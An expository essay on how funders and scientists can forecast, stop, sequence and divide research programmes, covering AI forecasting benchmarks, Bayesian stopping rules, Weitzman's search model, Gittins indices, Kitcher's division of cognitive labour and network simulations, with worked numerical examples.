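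The middle column is harder to interpret because the questions with the answer "no" are artificial. Wu and colleagues made them by having an AI model alter claims that had come true. One real finding was that certain drugs strengthen the painkilling effect of opioids in mice without worsening the side effects. The altered claim was that someone would show the same drug action without the stronger painkilling effect. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the real finding, on the grounds that such an exact result was unlikely to appear by the deadline, and "yes" to the altered one. Both answers were wrong, but the reason for the first was sensible, because very few results that specific appear by any given date. This finding was in the test only because it had appeared. The original paper also doesn't rule out that someone else found the altered result.

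Wu and colleagues also say the models did worse than always answering "no", but this compares scores on two different scales. Always answering "no" would be right 57% of the time because 57% of the questions were altered. The models' scores are adjusted so that favouring one answer doesn't help, and on that scale always answering "no" should score 50%.

The dates have a similar problem. CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, seven months after GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, and this can make even good forecasts look late. Suppose that a discovery is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next five years. Two and a half years is a sensible forecast, but if a test includes only discoveries that arrived in the first seven months, that forecast will be more than two years late on average. Some of the lateness may still be real. When asked in advance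 when AI would reach 83% on a test of using a computer, all the models gave dates later than the true one, May 2026. Human forecasters made the same kind of mistake about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

On a smaller set of 100 advances in AI, people correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which had the same background material. However, people answered after the events, and some may have partly remembered the news even though they were told to skip anything they recognised.

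### Why the results seem to conflict

One AI system beat experts at choosing between research ideas, while others were poor at predicting whether an advance would happen. Both results can be true because the tasks are different.

When a forecaster compares two ideas on the same benchmark, much of what she doesn't know affects both equally, so she doesn't need to know how hard the benchmark is or how high the winning score will be. Somebody has also already tested both ideas, so she can ignore the chance that the work never gets done. Predicting the result of one experiment means choosing among many possible outcomes, and small details of the set-up can change the answer. Whether and when an advance will happen also depends on who is working on it, how much money they have and how soon they publish. CUSP's question about the approach is based on the assumption that somebody succeeds, so forecasters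 don't have to predict whether or when that will happen.

A funder that has chosen a goal could therefore use a trained model to decide which of several methods to try first, at least in AI research, where thousands of past comparisons are available for training. It has much less reason to trust a model's prediction of whether the goal is achievable.

All the models in these tests have since been overtaken, and the scores are weak evidence of what the newest ones can do. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, accuracy on questions about the approach rose from 53% to 79%, but judgements of whether an advance would happen remained no better than guessing. CUSP's questions are so odd that a better forecaster might not score much higher. Any such test is also slow, because it has to avoid leaked answers by using events from after a model's training data ends. A new model can't be tested on many questions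 until months after its release, when a newer one may already be out.

### When the ideas are carried out

Even experts' scores for ideas on paper can be misleading. In an earlier study, specialists rated research ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from other specialists. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas of both kinds to 43 researchers, who carried them out, and reviewers then scored the finished work.

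Scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. On expected effectiveness, the AI's ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83 beforehand and trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 afterwards, although the later difference was small enough to be due to chance.

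Reviewers can be stricter once they see results, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the human ideas' effectiveness scores hardly fell. Part of the explanation may be that the AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic and used an automated ranking to pick the best. Choosing the most impressive of thousands favours ideas that look better than they are, as happens when drug companies screen many candidates with a poor test. Testing the ideas also took a lot of time. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours on each of the 35 ideas of this kind that Wen and colleagues used.

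## When should a research programme be stopped?

A forecast made at the start of a programme soon goes out of date, because each year of work gives some evidence about whether the approach is any good. A funder has to use that evidence to decide whether to pay for another year.

### What past spending can show

The money and time already spent on a programme are its sunk costs. Suppose two programmes each need another $10 million and have a 30% chance of producing a result worth $50 million, but one has already spent $2 million and the other $80 million. The funder should treat them alike, because in both cases she would be paying $10 million for an expected $15 million. If the chance were only 10%, the expected value would be $5 million, and she should stop both. It would be a mistake to continue the second programme because of the $80 million already spent, or to cancel it out of anger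 at that spending when the last $10 million is well worth paying.

A programme that has spent $80 million without a result will usually deserve a lower probability of success than one that has spent $2 million, but it may also have equipment and trained staff that make the remaining work cheaper. The funder should include both facts in her estimates of the remaining cost and the chance of success. She can then ignore the $80 million itself.

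### One programme and one doubt

Suppose a funder gives an approach a 50% chance of being sound. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the average wait is five years, and an unsound one never succeeds. Success is worth 100, and the work costs 5 a year.

After t years, a sound approach has a probability of e^(−0.2t) of having produced nothing, while an unsound one is certain to have produced nothing. Bayes' rule then gives

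chance that the approach is sound = e^(−0.2t) ÷ (e^(−0.2t) + 1)

The funder expects to gain this chance × 0.2 × 100 per year of further work. She should stop when that no longer covers the yearly cost, which happens when the chance falls to

cost ÷ (rate × prize) = 5 ÷ (0.2 × 100) = 0.25

It takes about 5.5 years of failure to get there. Giving up earlier or later is worse on average:

| Funder gives up after | Chance of success | Expected spending | Expected gain after costs |
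|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% | 9 | 7 |
| 5.5 years | 33% | 22 | 11 |
| 10 years | 43% | 36 | 7 |
| 20 years | 49% | 62 | −13 |

So one programme in three succeeds before the funder stops, and a quarter of those she abandons are sound. On average, a sound programme she abandons would have needed five more years and 25 more in funding to win a prize worth 100. But she can't tell which ones are sound, and for each one she rescued she would also have to keep paying for three that could never succeed. A funder who had dropped James Allison's cancer antibody might therefore have been following a good rule, even though the decision would look like a blunder in hindsight.

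When to stop depends heavily on the starting belief. If the funder had begun 80% confident that the approach was sound, she should wait 12.4 years instead of 5.5, so two people who differ only in their starting belief could disagree for about seven years about whether to stop. Doubling the prize extends the wait from 5.5 to 9.7 years. If a sound approach would succeed at a rate of 0.4 a year, the wait falls to 4.9 years, because failure is then stronger evidence against the approach. If the rate is only 0.1, the threshold is 50% and the funder should not start at all.

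Small errors in timing lose little, since one extra year after the threshold costs about 4.9 and returns about 4.5 on average. The funder can judge each year separately in this case because failure always lowers her expected gain from the next year. If the yearly chance of success could rise later, as it does near the upper limit of a log-uniform prior, she would have to look further ahead.

### Paying in stages

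In that example, the only possible news was success. Many projects also produce information along the way, which makes the option to stop more valuable.

Suppose a project has two stages, which cost 10 and 60. The finished result will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the first stage will show which. A funder who must commit to the whole project would spend 70 for an expected return of 50, so she should refuse. If she can stop after the first stage, she pays 10 for a half chance to spend another 60 and receive 100. Her expected gain is 10, so she should start.

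Half the time she will stop after the first stage. The 10 will not have been wasted, though somebody may complain that it was, since the project was worth starting only because she could stop it. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin use a similar example to make this point in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*. They think a funder should ask whether a project looks "good enough now to make taking a further look worth while".

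Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a general rule for projects with many small stages. The funder pays as the project goes along, gets the benefit only if she finishes it, and can stop at any point. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit of the finished project, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. She should continue if

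C < σ × φ(μ/σ) ÷ (1 − Φ(μ/σ))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the share of the curve to the left of it. The rule has no simple intuitive explanation, but its effect is easy to see. If finishing the project would cost 100, the lowest expected benefit that justifies continuing is:

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
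| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 200 | −104 |

The negative figure is the average benefit if the project had to be carried through to the end whatever happened. The funder would stop long before then unless the news was good. Similarly, an oil company may pay for a seismic survey at a site where it expects a well to lose money, because it will drill only if the survey is encouraging.

Roberts and Weitzman's stopping rule assumes that the funder learns steadily. Uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so a project that is half paid for has half its uncertainty left. If the funder learns nothing until the last stage, the option to stop is worth nothing. The rule also leaves out sudden breakthroughs, a serious omission for basic research, where years may pass without news. A funder should therefore consider how much uncertainty the next payment would remove, as well as how much there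 is.

Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to whether the US government should subsidise the development of liquid fuel from coal. In 1980, estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. They assumed that a $10 billion programme would remove $10 a barrel of uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation. On those figures, the government should have continued even if it expected coal fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil. But their calculation took the future price of oil as given. Oil became much cheaper during the 1980s, and research on coal could not have reduced the uncertainty about its price.

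### Which option to try first

A funder often has several ways to reach the same goal and can try them one after another. Suppose route A has a 60% chance of success and costs 30, while route B has a 20% chance and costs 6. If she tries the second route only when the first fails, her chance of success is 68% in either order. If she starts with A, she expects to spend 30 + 0.4 × 6 = 32.4. If she starts with B, she expects to spend 6 + 0.8 × 30 = 30. She should start with B, even though it is less likely to succeed, because it offers a higher chance of success per dollar.

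In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) proved a rule that also covers options with different rewards. He imagines closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward and a price for opening it. The searcher can keep only the best reward she finds. Each box has a reservation value, the reward in hand that would make her indifferent between opening that box and stopping. She should open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop when her best reward so far is higher than the reservation value of every closed box.

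For a box that contains either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, and that costs c to open, the reservation value is

R − c/p

If the prize is 100, route A has a reservation value of 50 and route B has one of 70.

In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one of them. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% a period. The department should start with omega because its reservation value is about 58, while alpha's is about 56. This is true even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and is worth 55.5 if developed alone, compared with 19.7 for omega.

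Omega often fails, but this does little harm because the department can then turn to alpha. When omega succeeds, the department saves the cost of developing alpha. The best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. If the department could afford to try only one of them, it should choose alpha, so the case for trying long shots first depends on having enough money left to try something else.

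Weitzman acknowledged that his rule applies only when opening one box gives no information about the others and the searcher opens one box at a time. He also assumed that she can't abandon a project halfway through, so the rule doesn't cover the decision a funder with a struggling programme has to make.

### Switching between programmes

Mathematicians study the decision to stop a research programme as a bandit problem (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), a choice among options of unknown quality where one learns about an option by trying it. According to Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, John Gittins and a colleague gave the first general solution in 1979. They assigned each option a number, now called the Gittins index, and showed that the best policy is always to work on the option with the highest index. The index is the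 highest average reward per unit of time that the option can offer if one may drop it at any moment, with later time and rewards counting for less.

Suppose programmes X and Y have the same prize and the same yearly cost. X has a 50% chance of being sound and, if sound, would succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year. Y has only a 30% chance of being sound but, if sound, would succeed at 0.4 a year. In this simple case, the programme with the higher index is the one more likely to succeed in the near future. X's expected rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% a year and Y's is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so the funder should start with Y. After about seven and a half months of work on Y without success, its expected rate will have dropped to 10%. From then on she should divide the work so that the two expected rates stay equal as they fall.

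A researcher can calculate each programme's index without looking at the other programmes, which makes the method practical. But the method works only if the programmes are independent, so that a failure in one gives her no information about another. Her estimate for a programme must also stay the same while she works on a different one. Rival programmes often violate both conditions, because they share assumptions and other laboratories keep publishing results on the programme she has set aside.

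Lizzeri and colleagues show that the index also fails when people can study one option while using another. It may then be best to study the option that looks worse, because good news about it would change the decision, while good news about the current favourite would not. They also note that even the best policy in the classical problem can settle permanently on the inferior option, because if that option succeeds, nobody has a reason to find out whether the other would have been better.

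### When the problem itself may be hard

The funder in these examples knows how quickly a sound approach would succeed. In practice, a materials scientist who fails to make a superconductor may have chosen the wrong kind of crystal, or the problem may take decades even with the right one.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can start a new approach to a problem at any time, at a cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and only a valid one can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, which determines how fast a valid approach succeeds. The researcher doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy.

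If she knew the difficulty, her best policy would be to work on each approach for a fixed time, then drop it for a new one and never go back. Each new approach is as promising as the last one was when she started it, so if it was right to leave the first approach after that time, it is right to leave each later one after the same time.

When she doesn't know the difficulty, the best policy is to return to approaches she has abandoned. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If we take his unit of time to be ten years, a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year on an easy problem and 0.1 on a hard one. Starting an approach costs a tenth of the prize, and the researcher discounts the future at 10% a year. As long as nothing succeeds, her best plan is:

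| Years | Work on |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10.6 | The first approach |
| 10.6 to 21.2 | The second approach |
| 21.2 to 22.5 | Both, with equal effort |
| From 22.5 | A third approach |

After the first approach has failed for 10.6 years, the chance that it is valid falls from 75% to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 60%. When the second approach fails for just as long, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach is valid also rises, from 41% to 43%, although nobody has worked on it in the meantime. The second failure suggests that the first approach may have failed because the problem is hard.

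Despite that increase, the first approach's rate of success slips from 5.18% to 5.16% a year, because a valid approach also takes longer on a hard problem. She goes back because the old approaches have become better relative to a fresh one. A fresh approach's rate has fallen much more, from 10.5% to 9.8%, and she would still have to spend resources to start it.

Solving Wu's equations for the same example shows that a researcher who knew the problem was easy should give each approach about 8 years, while one who knew it was hard should give each about 15. A researcher who doesn't know starts with 10.6 years and becomes more patient as failures build up. The return to old approaches lasts little more than a year here, but it is still a reason for laboratories to keep the notes, samples and code from work they have dropped, so that they can revive it easily.

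Wu notes that researchers can return to old work even when the difficulty is known, if some approaches look better than others from the start. They try the best approaches first, and eventually one they have already tried may look better than the untried ones that remain. The same is true of programmes X and Y, where the funder had only two options.

The model doesn't cover when a funder should leave the problem altogether. Wu's researcher pays to start an approach but not to work on it. She keeps starting new approaches forever if a hard problem is slow but solvable. If it is impossible, she eventually stops starting new ones but continues with those she has, because the work is free. Anyone who pays salaries also needs a threshold like the one in the first example.

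### Why a funded researcher may switch too late

Wu also considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve the problem. The investor can see whether she succeeds but not which approaches she is trying. The entrepreneur does all the work of coming up with a new approach but receives only a share of the prize. Suppose a new approach would add 15 to the expected prize and require effort she values at 10. It is worth starting, but if she gets half the prize, she would gain only 7.5, which is less than the effort is worth to her. She will therefore stay with her current approaches for longer than she should.

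The investor could offer the researcher a larger share, but would then keep less. Wu finds that when the difficulty is known, the researcher's share should be largest for an early success and shrink over time. An approach started early adds to the chance of success in every later year, so the investor benefits from encouraging the researcher at the beginning. When the difficulty is unknown, years of failure discourage the researcher, and the investor may do better to raise the share again. These results apply only to contracts under which the researcher keeps adding approaches at a moderate pace. Wu does not consider deadlines, which many funders use.

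Most academic researchers don't receive a share of a prize, but they may face a similar problem. A scientist who changes approach gives up years of specialised skill, while most of the benefit of a discovery goes to other people. Her wish to continue is therefore weaker evidence for a programme than it would be if she had as much to gain and lose as the funder.

### Results along the way

Interim results can help a funder judge a programme, because years without success are a crude measure. Suppose that in the first example, a sound approach has an 80% chance of reaching a certain milestone by the end of year three, and an unsound one has a 40% chance. By then, three years without success have by themselves lowered the chance that the approach is sound to 35%. If the programme misses the milestone, that chance drops to 15% and the funder should stop at once. If it reaches the milestone, the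 chance rises to 52% and she should continue until about year nine. Checking this milestone raises the expected gain from 11 to about 15.

The milestone is useful only because unsound approaches are less likely than sound ones to reach it. If both had an 80% chance, even an impressive success would not help the funder tell them apart.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) proposed a general way of telling good interim results from bad ones. He described a research programme as a series of theories with a shared "hard core" of ideas its supporters refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they change other assumptions instead. For example, astronomers who found a planet off its predicted path kept Newton's laws and looked for another body pulling on it. Lakatos thought this was often reasonable, so a failed prediction is not enough to condemn a programme.

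Lakatos judged a research programme by what changes to its theories led to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if its new theories predict surprising facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if it makes no new predictions, or if the ones it makes keep failing. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, and it came back after his death. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters explained each failed prediction afterwards.

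This test is sensible, as the milestone arithmetic shows. People can nearly always explain a result after the event, whether or not their programme is sound, so the explanation is almost no evidence that it is. A surprising prediction is much more likely to come true if the programme is sound, so its success is stronger evidence.

Lakatos also accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of pursuing a programme that solved problems of its own making. Carnap had set out to show how evidence can support scientific theories, and in Lakatos's view he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each paper solved a problem that an earlier one had raised, so the work looked productive to those doing it. Lakatos did not object to changing problems if the new one was more interesting than the old. A funder can apply the same test by asking whether anyone outside the programme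 would care about its latest result.

But Lakatos did not say when people must leave a degenerating programme, and he insisted that such programmes can recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend therefore called Lakatos's method "anarchism in disguise", according to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*. Supporters of a degenerating programme can always ask for more time because it might still recover.

One of Lakatos's own verdicts had to be reversed. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in average IQ were a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "at least a bit embarrassing" for Lakatos's method, although the method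 allows for such reversals.

Feyerabend was right that no deadline follows from the pattern of results alone. A funder can still set one, because she also knows what the work costs and what success would be worth. She can stop a programme that might still succeed if its chance of success is too small to justify the next payment. Two people with different costs can rationally stop at different times. In the first example, the funder should stop after 5.5 years, but a researcher who could continue alone at a cost of 1 a year should carry on for nearly 15.

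### Does the pace of failed attempts predict success?

Only someone who understands the science can apply Lakatos's test. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) looked for a signal that outsiders could measure. The study examined 776,721 applications for the main NIH research grant, made by 139,091 scientists between 1985 and 2015, along with records of start-up companies and terrorist attacks. It compared people who eventually succeeded after a run of failures with people who failed and then did not try again for at least five years.

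Those who eventually succeeded and those who did not had failed about the same number of times before their last attempt, so a rule such as "give up after three rejections" would not have separated them. Their first attempts were also about equally good. But the gaps between failures became shorter only in the group that eventually succeeded, and the groups had begun to differ by the second gap.

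Yin and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the early data in a grant proposal. For each part, an applicant either reuses the best recent version or writes a new one. Applicants who draw on enough of their past attempts keep the good parts, so they have less to rewrite and can try again sooner. Those who draw on too few lose good parts and keep starting again. In the model, a small difference in how many past attempts applicants draw on can determine whether they improve steadily or not at all.

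The timing of applicants' first three failures predicted who would eventually get a grant with an AUC of almost 0.7. Given one applicant who eventually succeeded and one who didn't, the method would pick the successful one about 70% of the time. That is well above chance but not strong evidence about any one person. If half of all applicants eventually succeed and the signal follows a bell curve in each group, an applicant whose timing is typical of the successful group has about a 57% chance of eventually getting a grant.

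The pattern fits the model, but scientists who are losing interest, or who have found money elsewhere, may also apply less often and then stop. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that the unsuccessful group was simply putting its effort elsewhere, but they could not observe what people did between applications. The evidence that successful applicants improved is also weaker for grants than for the other two kinds of attempt. Successful grant applicants' scores rose from the first application to the second, but chance alone would produce a similar rise about 9% of the time.

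Success in the NIH data also means winning a grant, not making a discovery. For a programme already under way, the nearest equivalent would be whether each failed experiment leads to a better one more quickly than the last did. A funder could ask for a record of this, but if she made funding depend on it, researchers could shorten the gaps between experiments by running easier ones.

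## How should effort be divided among rival approaches?

A lone researcher can usually work on only one approach at a time, so her main decision is when to switch. A large field, or a funder with enough money, can pursue several approaches at once. It may then be right to support an approach that everyone, including the people working on it, thinks is inferior.

### Building several prototypes

The economist Richard Nelson made a case for parallel research in 1961, using an invented example about fighter aircraft that Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, examines. An air force can build a prototype of any design in 20 months for $10 million. Each design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another 20 months and $50 million. If the design is poor, finishing it takes 50 months and $100 million. With k prototypes built at once, the chance that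 none is good is 0.6^k, so

expected cost in $ million = 10k + 50 + 50 × 0.6^k

expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6^k

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to 3, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

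The second prototype saves both time and money, even though it looks like duplication. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the air force should build three prototypes.

Scherer added the last row, which covers building one prototype, testing it and starting another only if the first is poor. Nelson had not considered this plan. It is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest, and it beats building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million.

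Funders can also combine parallel and sequential projects. Scherer describes a case where each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six rounds. The cheapest plan is to start 6 projects, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. The early rounds are small because a success would make the later ones unnecessary. Funders have a further reason to wait between rounds if researchers learn from failed projects.

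*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel projects mainly when the air force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. The atomic bomb project met at least the first two conditions. In 1942 the US government backed five ways of making the explosive material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The experts' ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separating uranium in centrifuges was one of the favourites in December 1941, but it proved too difficult, and the government cancelled the plant less than a year later.

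### Twenty researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, applies similar reasoning to a whole scientific community. One of his examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher argues that this was good for geology even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable on the evidence he had.

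Suppose that 20 researchers want to solve a problem and can use either of two independent methods. With n researchers, the chances of success are

method A: 0.8(1 − e^(−n/5))

method B: 0.5(1 − e^(−n/5))

Someone working alone would have a 14.5% chance with A and a 9% chance with B, so each researcher has good reason to prefer A. If all 20 choose it, the chance that they solve the problem is about 79%. If 13 use A and 7 use B, the chances are 74% and 38%, and the chance that at least one method succeeds is

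1 − (1 − 0.74)(1 − 0.38) ≈ 84%

This split is the best possible because each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before. The twentieth researcher on A adds only 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success, but she would add 2 points as the first researcher on B.

A small field should not divide itself in this way. Five researchers have a 51% chance if they all use A, and 49% if one of them switches to B. Kitcher gives a general condition for the case where at most one of the methods can work. If p is the highest chance a method can reach, N is the number of researchers and k is how quickly extra people help (1/5 in this example), they should divide when

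ln(p_A ÷ p_B) < kN

With 20 researchers, it is worth assigning at least one to approach B unless approach A is about 55 times as promising. With five researchers, that threshold drops to 2.7 times.

Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until enough people are working on them. The effort of a single researcher who moves to such a method is mostly wasted, so the field should divide its researchers between two methods only if it has enough people to give both a real chance.

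### When both methods share an assumption

The 84% depends on the methods being independent. Suppose instead that both work only if the same assumption about nature is true. To keep the comparison fair, let the chances of success for A and B separately stay exactly as before:

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | All 20 on A | 13 on A, 7 on B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79% | 84% |
| 90% | 79% | 81% |
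| 80% | 79% | 77% |

In the last row, A is certain to work with enough effort if the assumption is true. A can fail permanently only if the assumption is false, and then B fails too. Moving anyone from A to B therefore lowers the chance of success.

A much weaker method could be more useful here. Suppose method C can never have more than a 20% chance of success but doesn't need the assumption. Putting 17 researchers on A and three on C gives a 79.4% chance of success, slightly better than the 78.5% from putting everyone on A. A funder who wants to diversify should therefore ask what would make each approach fail, because five laboratories with different equipment may all depend on the same assumption.

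### Competing for credit

If researchers' own ambitions lead them to divide sensibly among methods, no one has to assign them. Kitcher suggests that scientists who want fame may divide up better than scientists who care only about the truth.

Suppose that in the example with independent methods, a prize goes to a random member of the group that succeeds first. If both methods work, each is equally likely to be first. When all 20 researchers use A, each has a 3.9% chance of winning. Anyone who moves to B alone raises her chance to 5.5%. Researchers will keep moving until 16 use A and four use B, when nobody can gain by switching. The chance of solving the problem is then 83%, close to the best possible.

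The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives credit only to the first person to make a discovery, however close the others were. Strevens argues that the rule directs effort well when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little to society, even though it seems unfair to people who worked just as hard.

The rule isn't best in every case. If both groups received a prize whenever both succeeded, the researchers in the example would settle at 13 and 7, which is the best split. But society would sometimes pay twice for the same result.

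Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that nobody hands out credit centrally. Scientists credit whoever they have heard of, so well-connected people may get the credit for work that others did first. For example, textbooks name a famous model of how cities become segregated after Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had published a more general version in the previous issue of the same journal. Rubin and Schneider argue that unequal credit can also push researchers away from the best division of labour. The arithmetic supports them. If a researcher who moved to B expected to lose half the credit she earned, her chance of the prize would be 2.8% instead of 5.5%, so she and everyone else would stay with A.

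### When news travels too fast

Even a field that starts out divided may settle on one approach too early. Zollman (2007) studied this with a computer simulation that we can picture as doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and the doctors don't know which. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then shares the results with the colleagues she is in touch with.

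A better new drug may give poor results for a while by chance. If every doctor hears about those results, they may all go back to the old drug and stop collecting evidence on the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong. If each doctor hears from only a few others, some may keep using the new drug long enough to see that it is better. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were slower to agree but more likely to choose the better drug.

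Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulation with a wider range of numbers. In the original, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Each doctor treated 1,000 patients at a time, so chance would typically move her results by about 1.6 percentage points, far more than the 0.1-point difference between the drugs. With six doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, poor communication improved the chance of choosing correctly by only about two percentage points. At 53%, the less connected group was slower and no more accurate.

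Zollman's result therefore applies to small groups facing a very difficult comparison with little data. Rosenstock and colleagues say that researchers usually can't tell whether they are in that situation, and that any group has better ways to improve its chances than communicating less. A funder could pay a few laboratories to continue the unpopular approach while everyone still reads everyone else's results.

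### Searching an unknown landscape

In *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor* (2010), Muldoon and Weisberg question the assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models that researchers know how many people are using each method and how likely each method is to succeed. Kitcher had answered a similar objection by saying that real scientists have at least a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded.

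The same two philosophers had proposed a different kind of model in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They represented possible approaches to a topic as points on a map, where higher ground meant more significant results. Scientists learned the height of a point only when one of them tried it. "Followers" preferred approaches that had already worked for others, while "mavericks" avoided anything that had been tried. The mavericks explored the map much more effectively, and adding some to a population of followers helped the followers too.

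In 2015 Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind these conclusions. They argued that seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the simulation had not shown a benefit from mixing strategies. In *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2017), Pöyhönen extended the model and found that diversity and learning from others helped only when the problem was difficult enough. This fits what Rosenstock and colleagues found with a quite different model.

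Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that only results that hold across many settings should guide real communities. One such result is that it helps to keep rival approaches going for a while before settling on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of making groups better at solving problems work for this reason. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that the delay may also make a field slow to accept a correct theory. Funders can't use the simulations to decide how long to wait or how many groups to support, because both answers depend on numbers that the modellers chose.

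### When nobody knows the deadline

Approaches may also differ in how long they take. If researchers need a solution within ten years, they may have to make risky assumptions and solve only the most likely version of the problem. With fifty years, they could start by training more people.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers how to divide effort when the deadline is unknown. His example is research on preventing a disaster from human-level AI, which he supposed might arrive "soon" (within 20 years) or "later" (20 to 70 years away). Most people then thought "later" much more likely, but there would also be more time for others to work on it. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth less the more work a problem will receive in total. The value of a unit of work for the early scenario, divided by its value for the later one, is therefore

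(chance of early ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total effort on later ÷ total effort on early)

Relevance means how useful today's work will turn out to be. It is usually easier to see what will help in the near future.

Cotton-Barratt asked a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

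So an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, although the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely. Extra work would be equally valuable on either if the early scenario had a third as much total effort as the later one, instead of a tenth, so the early scenario should not get most of the effort.

This calculation assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much others do in future. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase now leaves the total 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each scenario. The median estimate was three times as much on the later one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. He thought the truth lay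 between the two assumptions and weakly favoured more work on the early scenario.

The estimates came from only five to eight people and varied widely. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first calculation gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. The estimates are also more than a decade old. If a forecaster now thinks the two scenarios are equally likely and keeps the other estimates, the two calculations give ratios of 15 to 1 and 3 to 1 in favour of the early scenario.

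Cotton-Barratt also noticed a reason people may neglect early deadlines. If a disaster has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look foolish, even though the work may have been a good bet.

### When to try instead of choosing

If attempts are cheap, a funder may do better to try several approaches than to pay experts to choose one. Suppose that the values of ten approaches follow a bell curve, and that reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with those values. The approach the reviewers rate highest has an expected value 0.46 standard deviations above average. If the funder picks two at random, tries both and keeps the better one, the expected value is 0.56 standard deviations above average. If the reviewers' correlation were 0.6, their top choice would have an expected value of 0.92, and the funder would have to try four approaches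 to beat it, with an expected best of 1.03.

This assumes that a trial reveals an approach's true value. If the trial's result has a correlation of 0.5 with that value, trying two approaches gives 0.28, and even the weaker reviewers do better. A quick experiment that poorly predicts success at the real goal can therefore be worse than an expert's opinion. A funder can also combine the methods by trying the few approaches that reviewers like best.

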